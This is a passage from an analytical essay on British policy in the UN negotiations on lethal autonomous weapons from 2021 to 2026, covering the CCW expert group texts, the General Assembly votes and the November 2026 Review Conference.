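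These are good reasons for a ban even if a few uses would be lawful. A ban would still be hard to enforce, because a software change could turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people. In its 2024 submission, the UK did not specifically address a ban on targeting people, and answered calls for new rules with its general claim that the law has no gap.

### The expert group's reports and draft elements

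The expert group did not adopt the draft articles, but the report it agreed in May 2023 has the same legal basis. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) summarises the report's central requirement, that states comply with international law throughout a weapon's life. The group also advised states to limit target types, duration, area and scale when necessary. Both joint papers contain similar limits, though campaigners had asked for them too. The ICRC highlighted the group's confirmation that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". In 2024 the UK was still recommending its manual and the draft articles as "valuable outcomes" for the group.

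By then the group had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had the delegates work on a single text that he revised as they went. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has both tiers. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with humanitarian law. The draft articles contain almost identical language, which in both texts comes from the group's 2019 report. The rolling text also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

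For the regulated tier, the delegates provisionally agreed on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the UK's term "context-appropriate" with its critics' term "control". Under their text, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. These measures are close to what campaigners had wanted from the British policy of 2022, but the word "should" makes them recommendations rather than requirements.

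The provisions on weapons reviews use the same verb. But the December text improves on the joint principles by calling for a review whenever a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, which would cover much retraining. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the words that separate these measures from states' legal obligations, because the campaign wanted the text to become binding.

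The definition in the 2023 draft articles covered weapons that engage targets "with lethal force". Article 36 had objected that death is a possible outcome of using any weapon, not a characteristic of one. The December text also drops this phrase and includes weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

The drone over the trench was still not in the prohibited tier. The December text advised states to restrict LAWS to "military objects", which would seem to exclude a weapon that targets people. But by July 2026 the restriction to military targets was gone, and in August the ICRC complained about this and proposed its own ban. Reaching Critical Will had reported that some participants regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and the July draft required all three.

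The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. In den Bosch presented the result to diplomats the following week. His summary, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covered prohibitions related to humanitarian law, human judgement and control, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention a ban on targeting people. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks.

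The British delegation "warmly" welcomed the report and wanted further work to stay grounded in humanitarian law. Russia's delegate argued, much as the British did, that existing law fully applies, that nobody has shown a need for further prohibitions and that autonomy can reduce harm. But Russia wanted to leave the forms of human control to each state, whereas the UK had spent years asking governments to agree on good practice. According to a United Nations transcript from the closing session, Türkiye was ready to accept the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations.

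## Opposition to treaty negotiations, from the 2021 conference to 2026

Türkiye's condition touched on whether states should start negotiating a legally binding instrument at all, a question that had divided the talks for years. The UK opposed negotiations on the legal ground that existing law suffices. It also had a political argument about where states should make rules and how they should agree on them.

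### The argument for Geneva and consensus

The UK wanted to keep the subject in the CCW because the treaty's members include the states that are developing autonomous weapons, and a ban signed only by countries without such weapons would not remove any from use. The CCW works by consensus, so its members cannot adopt an agreement that those states oppose.

The United States, the UK's closest ally, and Russia, one of its adversaries, both made similar arguments in New York in November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the US delegate called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" because it drew on diplomatic, military, legal and technical experts from every interested state. Russia's delegate said that the expert group included all the key states doing research on the weapons, and that it balanced humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence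 interests".

Campaigners reply that consensus gives every opponent a veto, so the governments with the most to lose from a restriction can block it. In December 2021 Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states of using the consensus rule to "hold the majority of states hostage", as Klare reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022).

Campaigners cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as precedents. Governments that wanted to ban those weapons could not get agreement in the CCW, so they negotiated among themselves and invited others to join. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of both treaties. The UK joined both, and so had twice accepted that a treaty can be worth having without the largest military powers.

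The First Committee voted on resolutions supporting both treaties at the same 2023 meeting. The UK voted for each, Russia cast the only vote against each, and the United States and India abstained. India's delegate said that his country belonged to the CCW's own protocol on mines, which takes account of the defence needs of states with long borders, and had stopped making mines that detectors can't find. This is good evidence for the British argument, because India accepted a weak rule made by consensus but not the stronger treaty. But India still defends the use of anti-personnel mines, which the treaty's members have agreed to give up.

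The CCW has not produced even a weak binding rule on autonomous weapons. Its consensus rule keeps Russia in the talks but gives it no reason to agree to anything.

The UK did not insist on consensus for other weapons. It had worked through the General Assembly on space, and it belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Assembly adopted by a vote. Ten years later, Cuba's delegate was still calling that vote "premature". The simplest explanation is that the UK was willing to accept the limits in those treaties and had not seen a treaty on autonomous weapons that it wanted. That is a respectable reason to oppose a treaty, but it has little to do with which forum negotiates it.

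### The Review Conference of December 2021

At the expert group's August 2021 session, many governments called for an instrument combining prohibitions with positive obligations, meaning rules on how states must control weapons that remain legal. Lord Clement-Jones raised these calls in the House of Lords on 1 November. The defence minister replied that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument", and that in complex systems it was best to focus on effects.

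Clement-Jones said this put the government at odds with nearly 70 countries, and asked the minister to give British diplomats a mandate to support negotiations. The minister did not offer one. She said states had been unable to agree on a definition of the weapons, and that it mattered more to understand which characteristics would allow forces to use a system lawfully. Governments could then use that understanding to set "potential norms of use and positive obligations", though she did not say whether these obligations would be legal.

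The lack of a definition is a poor reason for refusing to negotiate, since states often settle definitions while negotiating. In 2023 Egypt's delegate complained that the cluster munitions treaty defined those weapons to suit what certain states produced. If Egypt was right, a government can protect the weapons it means to keep by helping to draft the treaty, which would be a reason for the UK to join in.

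Campaigners tried again a month later with *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021), dated 3 December. It was addressed to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, and copied to the Foreign Secretary and to Simon Manley, the UK's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Liddle was not among the recipients. The signatories, from Drone Wars, UNA-UK, Amnesty International UK, Article 36 and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, asked the UK to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and requiring meaningful human control over the rest. They counted 69 states in favour of a treaty.

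The expert group's draft report for that year proposed a new group to "negotiate and adopt by consensus an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The campaigners urged the UK to back this proposal at the Review Conference and to pursue a treaty with other governments whatever the conference decided.

The proposed mandate required consensus, so the UK could have let negotiations begin, argued for its own wording and still vetoed the result. Its fear of an agreement that left out the military powers therefore can't explain its reluctance to start. But negotiating carried other risks, because a government that takes part in treaty talks and then blocks the outcome has to defend itself in public, and the other delegations can adopt the finished draft in another forum.

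The conference met from 13 to 17 December. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists an unnamed British man, who may have been Liddle, as speaking in the general debate on the first day and in both main committees on the second. No British speaker appears on the list of closing remarks. The British delegation presumably followed the line the minister had given the Lords six weeks earlier.

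The members did not adopt the negotiating mandate. They gave the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and said it could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example. Experts told Klare that this was not a mandate for substantive work on a binding measure.

Klare, who did not mention the UK, blamed the failure mainly on Russia and the United States, which had both rejected a binding agreement in favour of a less restrictive code of conduct. British support for negotiations would probably not have changed the outcome, because Russia could still have objected, but it would have left the opponents more isolated. The UK's opposition was harder to dismiss than Russia's because the UK was a member of NATO and a party to both the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

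### The votes in New York

At the end of the conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said in a joint statement that they were willing to consider routes outside the CCW. One was the General Assembly, where a majority had already secured a treaty banning nuclear weapons without the states that possess them.

In October 2023, Austria introduced a draft resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, requesting a report from the UN Secretary-General. The committee adopted it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It adopted further resolutions on the subject in 2024, by 161 votes to 3 with 13 abstentions, and in 2025, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. The UK voted for all three.

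These votes were consistent with opposing a treaty because the resolutions did not commit any state to negotiate one. No British delegate spoke before the 2023 vote, but the American explanation shows how a government could support the resolution and still oppose a treaty. The US delegate told the United Nations committee that the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group in its work. She said that the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument and that her government would not support a parallel process outside the CCW. She recommended the draft articles that the UK had co-sponsored, and argued that states had to clarify existing law in this way before they could responsibly negotiate a treaty.

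The UK probably reasoned in much the same way, though the American explanation does not prove British motives. The resolution also gave the UK an opportunity to state its whole position, which it did in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General's report. The vote should be attributed to the UK, not to Liddle personally.

Russia saw the resolution as an attempt to move discussion of the weapons out of Geneva and voted against it. Its delegate objected to the text's attention to risks and human rights, and said that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators by making errors less likely. India voted with Russia to delete the paragraph referring to human rights, while the UK and the United States voted to keep it. The UK agreed with Russia that states needed no treaty, but was willing to let the General Assembly discuss the weapons and ask for a report.

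A large majority for a resolution is therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, so at least 34 of the governments that voted yes in 2023 are not among them.

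### British policy after Liddle

Liddle left Geneva in 2024, the year in which Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Neither change altered the British position on a treaty.

In September 2025 Brazil read the expert group a statement on behalf of 42 countries. The countries called the chair's rolling text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument", and said they were ready to begin. The UK was not one of them. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states that supported negotiations on this basis, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

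The British absence is revealing because the UK could have endorsed the statement as a starting point and gone on arguing for a voluntary document. The statement referred to "an instrument" without saying that it had to be binding, and some of the 76 states had never explicitly supported a treaty. The text also contained much that the UK had proposed.

It may have thought the text still needed work, since the group's mandate had more than a year to run. It may also have expected negotiations on an unspecified instrument to move towards a binding one, because most of the governments asking for them wanted that.

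The UK was among the ten countries that spoke most often at the expert group's session in March 2026. Of the 26 most active delegations, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 (nearly a third) did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Before the November conference, the head of Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states worldwide opposed a treaty, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

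### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates negotiated informally. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of countries outside the treaty. The UK valued consensus because it kept the important states inside the process, so it was awkward for the British argument that Russia, one of those states, had used consensus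 to exclude others.

The UK resisted binding rules but did not cause this disruption. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK opposed such rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that also said the UK resisted a new law and favoured a nonbinding agreement.

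The two reports differ on other countries. The Guardian grouped France and Germany with the UK, while Politico said France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and nonbinding parts and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both reports are cited second-hand, and neither summary quotes a British delegate, so they are weak evidence of what the UK said in the room. However, they agree on the UK's position, which matches what ministers had said since 2021.

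Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of the governments that wanted a treaty had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, leaving open whether it would be binding, and gave the expert group until 2028 to present its results.

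The members had moved slowly towards this point through three mandates:

| Year | Task given to the expert group | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | Not specified |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | Explicitly left open |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Still undecided |

Any member could have blocked any of these three mandates, so the UK must have been willing to accept them all. It objected to a commitment to binding rules, not to more talks or a written text. The latest mandate suits the UK fairly well because it keeps the work in the CCW, under the consensus rule and within humanitarian law.

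Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in the talks that produced the cluster munitions and nuclear ban treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

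The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged governments to "take the issue elsewhere", as Acheson had suggested in 2019. Talks elsewhere would almost certainly go ahead without Russia and probably without the United States, so any resulting treaty would bind neither. The UK would then have to decide whether to join anyway, as it joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.
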